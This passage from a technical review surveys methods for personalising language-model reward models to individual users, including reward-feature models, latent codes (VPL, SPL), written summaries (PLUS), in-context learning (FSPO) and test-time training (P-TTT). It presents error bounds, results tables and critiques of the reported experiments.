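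That answer also raised the weight on warmth, although Cleo may have cared only about length. A comparison between two equally warm replies of different lengths would help separate the two explanations. Ten answers constrain the user vector in at most ten directions, so with 32 features at least 22 directions remain unconstrained. The 32 weights can usually fit ten answers perfectly, and the loss then keeps falling as the weights grow without limit. The developer has to penalise large weights or stop the fitting early, and in both cases the result depends on where the weights started.

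Cai and colleagues therefore train the starting point. For each rater, their method adjusts the weights with one step on a tenth of that rater's comparisons and measures the loss on the other nine-tenths. It then changes the starting weights and the features to reduce that loss. On PRISM, accuracy for people outside the training set was 64.9%, compared with 63.1% for a version that fitted each person's weights without this training. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) instead has a network infer a probability distribution from the new user's answers and derive the weights from it.

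In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) arrived at nearly the same model by starting from recommender systems. Users' rewards can be arranged in a table with a row for every user and a column for every response, though almost all the cells are empty. If the table has low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns generate all of it, each row is a weighted mixture of those patterns, and a few filled cells can be enough to estimate that user's weights. Film recommendations work this way. There are too many possible responses to list as columns, so LoRe uses a network to compute the patterns for any response. PReF, a third method from around the same time, uses the same linear form.

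The linear form also makes the learned preferences easier to use. Bose and colleagues point to existing methods that train one language model per pattern and combine the models using any set of weights, so a developer doesn't have to train a new model for each user.

### How many raters, and how many answers from each?

The shared features have to come from raters, and a developer with a fixed budget can hire many people for a few comparisons each or a few people for many. Barreto and colleagues study this choice with an error bound. For a given reward model c, with probability at least 1 − δ,

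|L(c) − L̂(c)| ≤ (1 / 3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18 · g · m · ( V_within / n + V_between ) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

The terms are:

- L(c) is the model's average loss over the whole population of users, and L̂(c) is its average loss on the collected data. The paper caps and rescales the loss so that it lies between 0 and 1.
- m is the number of raters, and n is the number of comparisons from each.
- δ is the chance that the bound fails. For δ = 5%, g is about 3.7.
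- V_within is how much the loss varies from question to question for the same person, averaged over people.
- V_between is how much the average loss varies from person to person.

With many raters, the right-hand side is close to √( 2g · (V_within / n + V_between) / m ). Collecting more comparisons from each rater increases n, which shrinks only the V_within / n term. V_between stays the same because a developer who knows 100 people's preferences perfectly still has a sample of only 100 people. Adding raters increases m, which shrinks the whole expression.

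Suppose V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 5%. With 10,000 comparisons from 100 raters, the bound is 0.043. If each of those raters answered a million questions, the bound would still be 0.042. Spreading the original 10,000 comparisons over 1,000 raters lowers the bound to 0.011, and asking 10,000 raters one question each lowers it to 0.006. For any fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest with one comparison per rater.

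That advice needs some care because, as the previous section explained, one answer per person can't distinguish a divided crowd from people who all waver. The bound concerns how well the measured loss reflects the true loss, and it assumes a model that can already use each person's identity. To apply the bound to the two-stage method, Barreto and colleagues treat fitting w_h as part of the model, so each person also supplies the answers needed for that fit. In practice, this means recruiting many raters, asking each one enough questions to fit a user vector, and spending any further money on more raters.

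A second version of the bound applies to the model that training selects. It adds a term that grows only with the logarithm of the number of different models training could have produced, so a somewhat richer model needs little extra data.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analyse the new user's side of the problem. They use the same structure, with features learned from many people and then frozen for a newcomer. If everyone, including the newcomer, gives n answers, the newcomer loses an amount of reward that is at most proportional to

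√( d · C / (m · n) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / n )

where C measures the complexity of the features and some constants are left out. The first term is the error in the shared features, and it shrinks with the total number of answers from everyone. The second is the error in the user vector, and only the user's own answers reduce it. Park and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than an error proportional to √(d / n) in the worst case. However many raters the developer hires, halving this part of the error takes four times as many answers from the user. The constants are unknown, so the formula doesn't say how many questions to ask. It does say that the number should scale with d, the length of the user vector, and not with the much larger size of the network.

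These results depend on the assumption that the raters' vectors are diverse, meaning that they vary in every direction the features allow. If φ had a feature for formality and every rater gave it a weight of zero, the way φ computed that feature would have no effect on the predictions in training. The feature could then be computed arbitrarily, and it would be useless for a user who cared about formality.

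Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, makes the diversity requirement more precise. In each round of Kang's setting, a user asks something and chooses between responses, and the learner then refits its features and user vectors. Regret is the reward lost when the model's top-ranked response isn't the user's true favourite. The diversity condition requires the users' vectors to cover every direction in which an error in the features could change the best response. It holds whenever the vectors span all d dimensions, which takes at least d users. Under this condition, Kang proves that a simple learner, which always refits and follows its current best guess, keeps its total regret below a fixed limit however long it runs. Without the condition, Kang shows that the worst-case total for any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.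 At a logarithmic rate, the total from a million rounds would be only about twice the total from a thousand.

The second theorem may matter little, however. Both theorems assume that the set of candidate models is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and that every user's favourite response beats the runner-up by some minimum margin. Under those assumptions, two models that predict nearly the same choices must also recommend the same responses, which seems to guarantee the diversity condition. Kang's result for a fixed dataset in fact assumes only compactness and the margin. The margin assumption also rules out near-ties, which are common in real comparisons.

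The full-rank result is still useful for recruiting raters because it shows what their disagreements contribute. But it applies to a fixed set of users who all give feedback during training, and it doesn't guarantee quick learning. In Kang's main simulation, ten users with ten-dimensional vectors took part in 400,000 rounds, and total regret levelled off within the first 200,000, or about 20,000 per user.

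### Tests with synthetic users

Barreto and colleagues trained their model on 60,829 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with paired responses, and tested it on 985. The network was Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google language model, with its final layer replaced by one output per feature.

The experiments replaced human judgements with synthetic users to control how much users disagreed. A program measured 13 properties of each response, including its length, average word length, share of vowels, share of adverbs, and number of words that were synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user either liked or disliked each property, which allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different users, and always chose the response with the higher total score across these properties. In the standard setting, 60 users acted as raters, and each had a 70% chance of liking any property. The reward model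 was not given the 13 measurements and had to learn its own features from the raters' choices.

The researchers then fitted the model to 500 held-out users. With 32 learned features, its accuracy depended on the number of answers from each user as follows.

| Answers from the new user | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
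| 50 | 77.7% |
| 70 | 78.4% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A pooled reward model predicted 62.6% of the same users' choices without using any answers from them. The personalised model was less accurate than this with five answers or fewer, but about eight percentage points more accurate with ten. Its accuracy with 30 answers is uncertain, with a 99% confidence interval of about 69% to 84%, but the gain between 10 and 90 answers is clear.

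A user vector that gets most of the important weights right will predict most choices, so the model didn't need to identify these users' preferences exactly. Ten answers couldn't have been enough for that, because identifying 13 likes and dislikes takes about 11.5 bits of information in this setting, and ten two-way answers provide at most ten bits.

Accuracy rose as the number of raters increased from 20 to 100, as the bound suggests. Greater disagreement between users sharply reduced the pooled model's accuracy but barely affected the personalised model's when it had 32 or more features.

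Another comparison shows the importance of recording who made each choice. The researchers froze all but the final layer of the trained pooled model, then fitted a separate final layer to each new user's ten answers. This reached only 62.9%, no better than the unchanged pooled model. They argue that features learned from pooled data don't capture the differences between people. If half the raters like adverbs and half dislike them, their choices cancel out, so pooled training gains little from representing adverbs. The layer's size may also have contributed, since it had 1,024 weights per user instead of 32. Non-linear and in-context methods did even worse on these users with ten answers.

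The researchers also checked whether better predictions lead to better responses. Two larger Gemma models wrote 40 responses to each test prompt. The pooled model and the personalised model, fitted with 30 answers per user, each selected the response it predicted the user would like most. The synthetic user's true preferences determined which selection was better. The personalised model's selection was better more often, and its advantage grew with the number of responses to choose from.

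Tests on these users show that the method can recover preferences of the form it assumes, but not that people have such preferences. These users' tastes are weighted sums of a few features, and they never make mistakes, tire or change their minds. If noise alone explains the inconsistency in the repeat study described earlier, even a perfect model could predict at most 80% of those people's choices.

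Another test came closer to human judgement by using public reward models as the users. These models were trained on human comparisons, so each roughly reflects the tastes of some group of people. The researchers used eight of them on UltraFeedback and ten on a dataset called PersonalLLM. They kept only the pairs on which at least three models disagreed with the majority, trained on all but one of the models, and then fitted the remaining one with 50 answers. In most cases the personalised model matched or beat the pooled one. But each training set had only seven or nine raters, and the selected pairs left out most of the easy agreement that real use would include. Barreto and colleagues suspect that the advantage would be larger with the real people behind these reward models, because each reward model combines many people's judgements and so smooths out some of their differences.

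### Assigning users to groups

A less demanding option is to sort users into a few groups, as in the two-type example. Park and colleagues give an algorithm that fits K reward models at once and assigns each person to the one that makes their recorded answers most probable. The developer can then train K language models instead of one per user, and would only need enough answers from a newcomer to identify their group.

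Choosing K, the number of groups, trades off bias and variance. With few groups, each has plenty of data, but its members may want quite different things from the group's average. Adding groups makes the members of each more alike, but leaves less data to fit each model and raises the chance of assigning someone to the wrong group. The error bound includes both effects, with one term that grows with K and another that shrinks as the groups become more uniform. It also falls more slowly with extra data than the bound for individual user vectors, partly because it has to hold for every possible way of sorting people into groups.

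Park and colleagues compared the two approaches on Reddit TL;DR, using the five workers who had made the most comparisons. Each supplied 5,373 comparisons for training and 1,238 for testing. With the LLaMA3 8B model, both individual vectors and two clusters predicted choices significantly better than a pooled model, as long as training could also change the upper layers of the network. When they froze the whole language model and trained only a linear layer on top, individual vectors did worse. This agrees with Barreto and colleagues' finding that it matters how the features are learned. The experiment did not test learning from a few answers, though, because all five workers were in the training data and each had given thousands.

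### What if a user's taste lies outside the learned features?

Suppose a user always prefers the response that cites its sources, but no rater cared about sources, so the model has no feature for them. If the response with sources is also the longer one in 70% of comparisons, the model will learn a positive weight for length and correctly predict 70% of the user's choices. More answers will make the estimate of that weight more precise but won't raise the model's accuracy above 70%. The agent may then write longer replies without adding sources, which the user has no reason to like.

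Such a user also looks the same as an inconsistent one in the model. The length of the user vector acts as the rationality coefficient β, because doubling every weight makes the predicted choices more decisive. When the features can't explain someone's answers, the best-fitting weights are small, just as they are for a person who guesses. Repeating a question could help separate the two, since a user with a firm taste that the features don't capture will give the same answer again.

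A linear model can still describe complicated preferences, because its features can be complicated functions of the prompt and response. For example, a weight on length can't describe a user who likes medium-length replies best, but the network could learn another feature that peaks at medium length. It could also learn one that is high for short replies to coding questions and long replies to medical ones. The network will learn such features only if enough raters have those tastes, and the features can't depend on circumstances that the prompt leaves out.

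Restrictions on the weights can also prevent a model from representing some people's preferences. LoRe requires each user's weights to be zero or positive and to add up to one, so with a single feature every user gets the same reward function. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested this on synthetic users, many of whom had opposite tastes. With one feature, LoRe correctly predicted 50.9% of choices, about the same as guessing, while a version that allowed negative weights reached 89.0%. LoRe reached 88.8% with two features, as we would expect if it learned the same feature twice with opposite signs.

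The evidence from real people is much weaker than the synthetic results. Bose and colleagues originally reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices by new PRISM users, against 61.0% for a pooled model, with fewer than four examples per person. Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the code released with LoRe. It stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a list, so a model could identify the rejected response by its extra brackets and quotation marks. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, LoRe's accuracy in their runs fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it was built on. They report that LoRe's developers, in private correspondence, attributed the difference from the published figures to this error. LoRe was also one of the five earlier methods in Cai and colleagues' comparison, where it was about a point behind the pooled model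 for new users on PRISM and slightly ahead on Reddit TL;DR.

Eldagla and colleagues then tested the linear form. They split each user vector into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation from it, fitted both, and measured how much accuracy fell when they set every deviation to zero. On 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, the loss was indistinguishable from zero. The shared part accounted for the whole gain of three percentage points over the original reward model. Limiting the test to the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons made no difference. For 60 held-out users, fitting a personal deviation to five answers lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and it did not beat using the shared part alone with any number of answers up to 50.

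To check that their method could find personal preferences at all, the researchers altered the numerical descriptions of real PRISM responses so that two groups of users had opposite tastes along one direction. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%, so there was enough data per person to detect a strong preference of this kind.

But the planted preference was designed to fit the model's features, so this check can't rule out that the features miss some real tastes. Eldagla and colleagues, like Cai and colleagues and the original LoRe experiments, started from the frozen internal representation of an existing reward model that doesn't distinguish between people. The UltraFeedback and Reddit TL;DR experiments above suggest that such a representation is a poor basis for predicting personal preferences. The real differences between people could also be small, or too inconsistent to predict. Separating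 these explanations would require repeating the test on the same people, using features trained from the start on data that identifies each rater.

Averages can also hide poor results for some people. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues' method was right 64.9% of the time for new users overall but only 37.9% for the worst-served tenth, which is below chance. Some of this is bad luck, because if the model were equally good for everyone and each person's test had 15 comparisons, the unluckiest tenth would score only about 43%. The rest could come from people with unusual tastes, for whom the shared features or the starting weights lead to wrong predictions.

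An agent could protect these users by setting aside some of their answers and returning to the pooled model if the personalised one predicts them no better. This safeguard is weak when there are few answers. In Barreto and colleagues' test with ten answers, the personalised model was right about 70% of the time and the pooled model about 63%. If the two were compared on ten further answers, the personalised model would get less than one more right on average, while chance typically moves each model's score by about one and a half.

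## Can a model infer a user's preferences from past choices without a fixed list of features?

A reward-feature model describes each user by weights on features it learned before that user arrived, so it misses any preference those features don't capture. Several other methods don't use a fixed list of features. Most of them train a neural network to predict a user's next choice from their past choices. The methods differ in what they store about each user and what they compute when a new user arrives.

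### A vector for each known user

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) presents personalised RLHF (P-RLHF), a framework that records who made each comparison and learns a separate vector for each rater. The network combines a rater's vector with the text, for instance by placing it before the prompt as if it were a few extra words. Unlike a weight on a feature, the vector can change the output in any way the network can learn.

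P-RLHF can also skip the reward model by building on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons themselves. DPO starts from the objective in the last step of the standard pipeline, the reward minus a drift penalty. The best possible policy for that objective makes each response's probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / λ ). Solving for the reward gives

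r(x, y) = λ · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which leaves

loss = −log σ( λ · log( π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x) ) − λ · log( π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x) ) )

Suppose training has made the short reply about the kettle twenty times as likely and has not changed the probability of the full-page reply. If λ is 0.1, the implied reward gap is 0.1 × log 20 = 0.3, and the predicted chance that a rater picks the short reply is 0.57.

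The personalised version, P-DPO, replaces π(y|x) with π(y|x, u), where u identifies the rater. If Ana picks the short reply and Ben picks the full page, their choices push the same probabilities in opposite directions under ordinary DPO. P-DPO can make the short reply more likely with Ana's vector and the full page more likely with Ben's.

A new user has no vector, so P-RLHF uses a generic one for any unidentified user. Training has to fit the generic vector too, for example by hiding the rater's identifier in some comparisons. This vector then represents the average rater, and newcomers get roughly what a pooled model would give them. To do better, the developer has to collect comparisons from the newcomer and train a vector for them. Li and colleagues tested P-RLHF on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using comparisons of summaries, and it matched individual raters' preferences better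 than non-personalised models did. Researchers have since tested P-DPO on returning participants, as a later section describes.

### A code computed from the user's choices

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes the user vector instead of looking it up. An encoder network reads a user's comparisons and outputs a mean μ and a variance s² for each entry of a vector z, called the latent code. A decoder network then uses z to score responses. For a new user, the developer only has to run the encoder once, with no further training.

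The two networks train together. For each comparison, the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z) ) + κ · KL( q(z|D) ‖ N(0, I) )

Here D is the user's set of comparisons, and q(z|D) is the normal distribution, with means and variances given by the encoder, from which z is drawn during training. N(0, I) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every entry. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far q(z|D) is from N(0, I), and κ sets the strength of this penalty. For a single entry with mean μ and standard deviation s, the divergence is (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²) / 2. It is zero when μ = 0 and s = 1, and 0.82 when μ = 1 and s = 0.5. The penalty makes the encoder less likely to memorise individual comparisons, because every entry that carries information about a user adds to the loss.

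The penalty is smallest when the encoder outputs μ = 0 and s = 1 for everyone. The code is then pure noise, and the decoder learns to give it no weight. Once that happens, putting information into the code no longer lowers the loss. This failure, called posterior collapse, turns VPL back into a pooled reward model.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL often collapses. They used two sets of constructed users based on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the responses on several qualities. In UF-P-2, one type of user always picks the response rated higher for helpfulness, and the other always picks the one rated higher for honesty. UF-P-4 adds a type for instruction-following and a type for truthfulness. They counted how many of the code's 1,024 entries had means that varied noticeably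 between users. On UF-P-4, none did, with either a 3-billion- or an 8-billion-parameter model, at any of the three values of κ they tried.

An overly strong penalty doesn't explain the collapse. On UF-P-2, both models collapsed at the smallest κ, 3 × 10⁻⁷, but not at ten times that value. At the smallest κ, a divergence of 0.82 in all 1,024 entries would add only 0.00025 to the loss, compared with 0.69 for guessing a choice at random. Kim and Kim suggest instead that the encoder struggles to extract a stable signal from long and ambiguous texts, and that the decoder can already predict many choices from the prompt and responses alone.

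A code that varies between users may still barely improve predictions. In VPL's most active setting with the 3-billion-parameter model on UF-P-2, 88% of the code's entries varied, but VPL predicted 62.4% of choices correctly, compared with 62.3% for a pooled model.

To find a remedy, Kim and Kim looked at a simpler dataset called Pets, whose users disagree about dogs and cats. They reversed all of a user's choices to create an imaginary person with opposite tastes, then ran the encoder on both. In a model whose code worked, the mean changed sign and the variance stayed the same. In a collapsed model, neither changed. Their method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), trains the encoder towards the first pattern by adding a term to the loss:

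½ · ( 1 + cos(μ, μ′) ) + η · ½ · ( 1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′) )

Here μ′ and ℓ′ are the means and log-variances computed from the reversed choices, ℓ is the original log-variances, and η is the weight of the second part. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The first part is therefore 1 if the encoder gives a user and their opposite the same mean, and 0 if the two means are mirror images.

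SPL makes two further changes. It transforms z so that its distribution can be more complicated than a bell curve, while keeping information that reverses when the choices are reversed separate from information that doesn't. It also lets z rescale the decoder's representation of each response. On UF-P-4 with the larger model, the pooled model reached 57.4%, the transformation alone 59.1%, the transformation with the mirror term 62.1%, and all three together 62.2%. On UF-P-2, the gain over the pooled model was only about one percentage point.

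Those tests supplied up to eight comparisons per user. SPL lost most of its advantage when the 3-billion-parameter model received only two to four, the number a real user might be willing to answer. It correctly predicted 58.1% of choices on UF-P-4, against 56.9% for the pooled model.

### A written summary

Users can't interpret a list of 1,024 numbers that describes them, and a language model trained on text may also use it poorly. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PLUS, a method that stores a short written summary instead. One language model reads a new user's past conversations and writes the summary. A reward model then reads the summary along with each prompt and response.

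An untrained summariser often picks out the wrong details. In a version of Pets where half the users prefer to discuss dogs and half prefer to discuss cats, one summary from the untrained model said that the user preferred short, factual information, which doesn't help predict which animal the user prefers. After training, the summariser wrote that a user wanted to read about cats and not dogs.

Nam and colleagues train the summariser by checking whether its summaries help to predict choices. They sample a summary z, have the reward model use it to predict another choice by the same user, and give the summariser

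reward = log σ( r(x, chosen | z) − r(x, rejected | z) )

A summary scores −0.11 if it leads the reward model to assign the user's actual choice a probability of 0.9, and −0.69 if it leaves the probability at 0.5. This step needs reinforcement learning because the score arrives only after the summariser has chosen every word, and a gradient can't pass back through those choices. The researchers train the summariser with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, and alternate this with training the reward model on the latest summaries.

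On UF-P-2, a 3-billion-parameter summariser and a half-billion-parameter reward model correctly predicted 69.4% of choices when both were trained, and 59.9% when only the reward model was trained. A trained 3-billion-parameter reward model using summaries from GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the summariser, predicted 59.3%. A general-purpose summary can be accurate but omit the fact the reward model needs.

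In the same experiment, a reward model given the user's true type in words reached 69.1% accuracy, so the PLUS summaries worked about as well as stating the type. The remaining errors probably came from misjudging which response GPT-4 had rated more helpful or more honest. On UF-P-4, PLUS reached 62.1% and the model given the true type reached 70.6%, so the PLUS summaries left out more of the relevant information there.

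Written summaries can also describe tastes that no rater in the training data had. Nam and colleagues trained several methods on users who liked dogs or cats, then tested them on users who liked rabbits or birds. PLUS predicted 93.7% of choices, compared with 72.5% for a reward model with the past comparisons in its prompt and 44.8% for VPL. PLUS's reward model could already interpret the word "rabbits" in a summary, while VPL's code had only been trained to separate dogs from cats.

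The results on real people's data were weaker. In PRISM, PLUS used five of a person's conversations to predict their choices in the sixth. It was right 62.9% of the time, against 59.8% for a pooled model, but these people were all in the training data. All the personalised reward models did poorly on held-out users.

Nam and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the summaries of 308 held-out PRISM participants. Its personalised responses won 72% of comparisons with its ordinary ones, as judged by a reward model that used the participants' survey answers. The participants didn't compare the responses themselves, and their survey answers are no substitute for that, so the 72% doesn't measure human preference.

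A summary does have the practical advantage that users can read it, and the researchers suggest letting them edit it or delete parts. It also works with any language model that accepts text, so it can serve as a simple external memory.

### Past choices in the prompt

Another option is to put the user's comparisons in the prompt, which requires no computation in advance. A language model can often pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt (in-context learning), but it may need training to do this well with preferences.

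*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) provides that training. Each training example contains several comparisons from one user, followed by a new question and two responses that the same user has compared. The loss, IPO, resembles DPO but has a fixed target. With λ at 0.1, the target is to raise the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's to about 150 times its starting value. After training on many users, the model can personalise its responses to a new one without any change to its weights. In an optional extra step, the model first writes a description of the user from the comparisons, then answers using both the description and the comparisons.

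This training requires several comparisons from each of many users. Singh and colleagues used language models to generate more than a million synthetic preferences. For their main task, Roleplay, they created 1,500 personas that varied in age, gender and location. They wrote some questions that anyone might ask and others that suited a particular trait, such as one about retirement for an older person.

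Here too, responses to the same question tended to be too alike, so the researchers had a model list different viewpoints and write an answer from each. For a question about learning to cook, these might be watching videos, following a recipe book or taking a class. Doing this with several models lowered the average similarity between responses from 0.94 to 0.71, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

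GPT-4o then made each persona's choices. Often the persona's description didn't determine which response the persona would prefer. For example, a persona whose description didn't mention diet might choose a vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. In such cases GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a detail to the description that would justify the same choice in future. The researchers also presented each pair in both orders and discarded choices that depended on the order. They generated new data if the personas disagreed with one another too much.

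Adding details cut the average entropy of a persona's choices from 0.64 nats, equivalent to a 66-to-34 split between two options, to 0.13 nats, equivalent to a 97-to-3 split. A persona with a 97-to-3 split would repeat its choice 94% of the time, while the people in the repeat study described earlier did so 68% of the time. Consistent users make it easier for a model to learn how examples relate to later choices, but they provide little training on contradictory answers.

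On Roleplay, a language model that knew each simulated user's persona judged the responses. FSPO beat the base model, Llama 3.2 3B, in 82.6% of comparisons, or 90.3% with the written description. The base model won 90.9% when given the full persona. But a model trained with ordinary IPO, without the user's comparisons in the prompt, won 72.4%, so about two-thirds of plain FSPO's lead over 50% could come from training that improves responses for everyone.

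Singh and colleagues also recruited 50 people through the online recruitment service Prolific. Participants first judged pairs of responses, which became the examples in FSPO's prompt. They then compared FSPO's responses with a baseline's on 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO's responses to the base model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied responses without preference training 72.3% of the time.

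This is much better evidence than a simulated judge can provide, because the people who gave the examples also judged the results. It still doesn't show that their examples caused the improvement. Neither baseline had ordinary preference training, which was enough to win 72.4% of the simulated comparisons. A comparison with FSPO responses based on another participant's examples would have separated the effect of the examples from the effect of the training. The questions were also about everyday recommendations, such as travel, and not about political or moral values.

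### Weights that change for each user

The remaining methods change some of the model's own numbers when a user arrives. Cai and colleagues change very few. Their method, meta reward modelling (MRM), gives each user a weighted combination of two learned reward functions, so it is a close relative of the reward-feature models. It stores two weights per user and finds them with one training step from a shared starting point w₀:

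w_u = w₀ − α · ∇L_u(w₀)

Here L_u is the loss on the user's few answers, ∇L_u is its gradient and α is the step size. Training sets w₀ so that this single step helps as much as possible, and w₀ may differ from the weights that suit the average rater.

MRM also gives more weight to raters whose choices it predicts badly. It multiplies each rater's loss L by σ( (L − τ) / 0.5 ), where τ is the median loss in the current batch. A rater whose loss is 0.5 above the median gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below gets 0.27. The benefit is uncertain. When Cai and colleagues removed this weighting, accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points for new PRISM users and by 0.7 for the worst-served tenth, but both changes are within about one standard deviation of the results across repeated runs.

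Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, change far more numbers but do it with a simple formula. Their method is called preference-aligned test-time training, or P-TTT. In some layers of the reward model, the network computes a list of activations k for each response and multiplies it by a matrix W. P-TTT gives each user a personal copy of W and updates it once for every past comparison:

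W ← W + η · v · ( k_chosen − k_rejected )ᵀ

The lists k_chosen and k_rejected are the activations at the last token of each response. The vector v comes from the model's final scoring layer and points in a direction associated with higher rewards. The researchers set the step size, η, to 0.5. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a matrix the same size as W.

To see what this does, consider a single layer and a new response with activations k. After updates from all of the user's past comparisons, the response's score changes by

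η · c · Σ ⟨ k_chosen − k_rejected , k ⟩

where the sum runs over the comparisons and c is the same for every response. A response gains if it resembles the ones the user chose more than the ones they rejected.

This is closely related to the training step in the earlier Cleo example, which added half the difference between the two replies' feature scores to Cleo's weights. P-TTT makes the same kind of adjustment using thousands of activations instead of two features. It also trains the whole network in advance so that these adjustments help predict a user's other choices.

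Each update has a fixed size, regardless of how confidently the model would have predicted the choice. Within a layer, the order of the comparisons doesn't matter, and two opposite answers to the same question cancel out. The model needs no gradient calculation when a user arrives, and the prompt no longer has to include the past comparisons. In Wang and colleagues' tests, P-TTT was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as a reward model with the comparisons in its prompt, and 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning the model for each user.

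### Do the models use the user's choices?

Adding a user's past comparisons to the prompt might improve a model's predictions even if the model ignores which responses the user chose. Wang and colleagues tested this by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some of a user's past comparisons and leaving the text unchanged. They kept only the swaps after which every constructed user who fitted the new labels would prefer the opposite response to the new question. They then counted how many initially correct predictions changed.

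Reward models given the comparisons in their prompts changed only 14.05% of these predictions, while P-TTT changed 77.81%. The swaps reversed the right answer, so every change was also a correct prediction for the reversed user.

Telling the model to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. It raised the share of changed predictions from 6.8% to 9.0% on UF-P-2 but lowered it from 20.8% to 8.2% on UF-P-4.

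The in-context models used the examples in some way. Adding them raised a half-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the UF-P-2 training data from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new questions was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. The models could have memorised training cases this way. Each case came with four comparisons drawn from a pool of 100, and there are 3.9 million ways to choose four from 100, so the selection alone could identify a training case almost uniquely, whatever the labels were.

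P-TTT's much higher figure follows partly from its design. Swapping the labels of a comparison reverses the sign of its update, so swapping all of them reverses the total adjustment in a single layer. Suppose the model starts with a reward gap of 0.2 between two responses and the user's comparisons add 1.0, for a total of 1.2. After a full reversal, the gap is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, and the prediction changes. With a starting gap of 2.0, the reversal would reduce the total from 3.0 to 1.0, and the prediction would stay the same. The 77.81% figure shows that the user's comparisons usually outweighed the model's initial reward gap.

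That sensitivity could be a disadvantage with real people, who sometimes pick the response they like less. Someone who picks their preferred response 80% of the time will make four choices without an error only 41% of the time. The constructed users in this test never made mistakes, so a model could benefit from responding to labels without the risk of following a wrong one.

### Comparing the results

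The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly in Wang and colleagues' tests. All methods used a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, and each test case came with four past comparisons. The users in PersonalLLM are weighted mixtures of ten public reward models, and half of the test cases came from users outside the training data.

| Method | What it stores about a user | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
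|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | Nothing | 49.88 | 58.35 | 48.83 |
| VPL | A latent code | 50.16 | 57.73 | 50.07 |
| SPL | A latent code | 52.68 | 58.80 | 50.18 |
| PLUS | A written summary | 51.76 | 58.86 | 50.65 |
| In-context learning | The comparisons | 53.33 | 60.46 | 51.05 |
| MRM | Weights on shared reward functions | 69.55 | 59.40 | 58.23 |
| P-TTT | Altered matrices | **75.40** | **64.00** | **61.27** |

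With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, P-TTT again did best on all three, at 74.48%, 64.60% and 62.50%.

The pooled model scores about 50% on UF-P-2 because of how researchers select the data. Nam and colleagues removed every pair on which all users agreed, and the pooled score suggests that Wang and colleagues used a similar selection. With only two types of user, the types disagree on every remaining pair. Whichever response a pooled model favours is right for one type and wrong for the other, so the model scores 50% however well it judges quality. On UF-P-4, the types can split three to one, so a pooled model can beat chance by predicting the majority's preference.

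P-TTT's 25-point lead on UF-P-2 was therefore measured on questions that divide users. If only one request in ten divided users, and the two methods did equally well on the rest, the overall lead would be about 2.5 points. The task is also simpler than learning a real person's tastes, because the same two types of user appear in training and testing, and each type's choices are always consistent. If the types disagree on every past comparison, a model that predicted GPT-4's ratings perfectly could identify a user's type from a single comparison.

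The models are also small, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may make better use of labels in a prompt. But Nam and colleagues found some evidence against this: in-context reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters still did worse than PLUS with 3 billion.

Earlier studies reported quite different figures for some of the same methods. The next table shows the percentage of choices predicted on UF-P-2 in three studies.

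| Method | PLUS study (0.5B model) | SPL study (3B model) | P-TTT study (0.5B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 58.1 | 62.3 | 49.9 |
| VPL | 58.4 | 62.4 | 50.2 |
| SPL | – | 63.3 | 52.7 |
| In-context learning | 59.6 | – | 53.3 |
| PLUS | 69.4 | – | 51.8 |

The three studies built their datasets differently, though they use the same name for them. Kim and Kim trained on 55,636 cases and Wang and colleagues on 7,516. The larger set probably includes pairs on which both types of user agree, which would explain its pooled model's score of 62%. The pooled score of 58% in the PLUS study is harder to explain, because removing all agreed pairs should have lowered it to 50%. Ties might be responsible. If two responses have equal ratings for helpfulness but not for honesty, only one type of user has a preference, and a pooled model can learn it.

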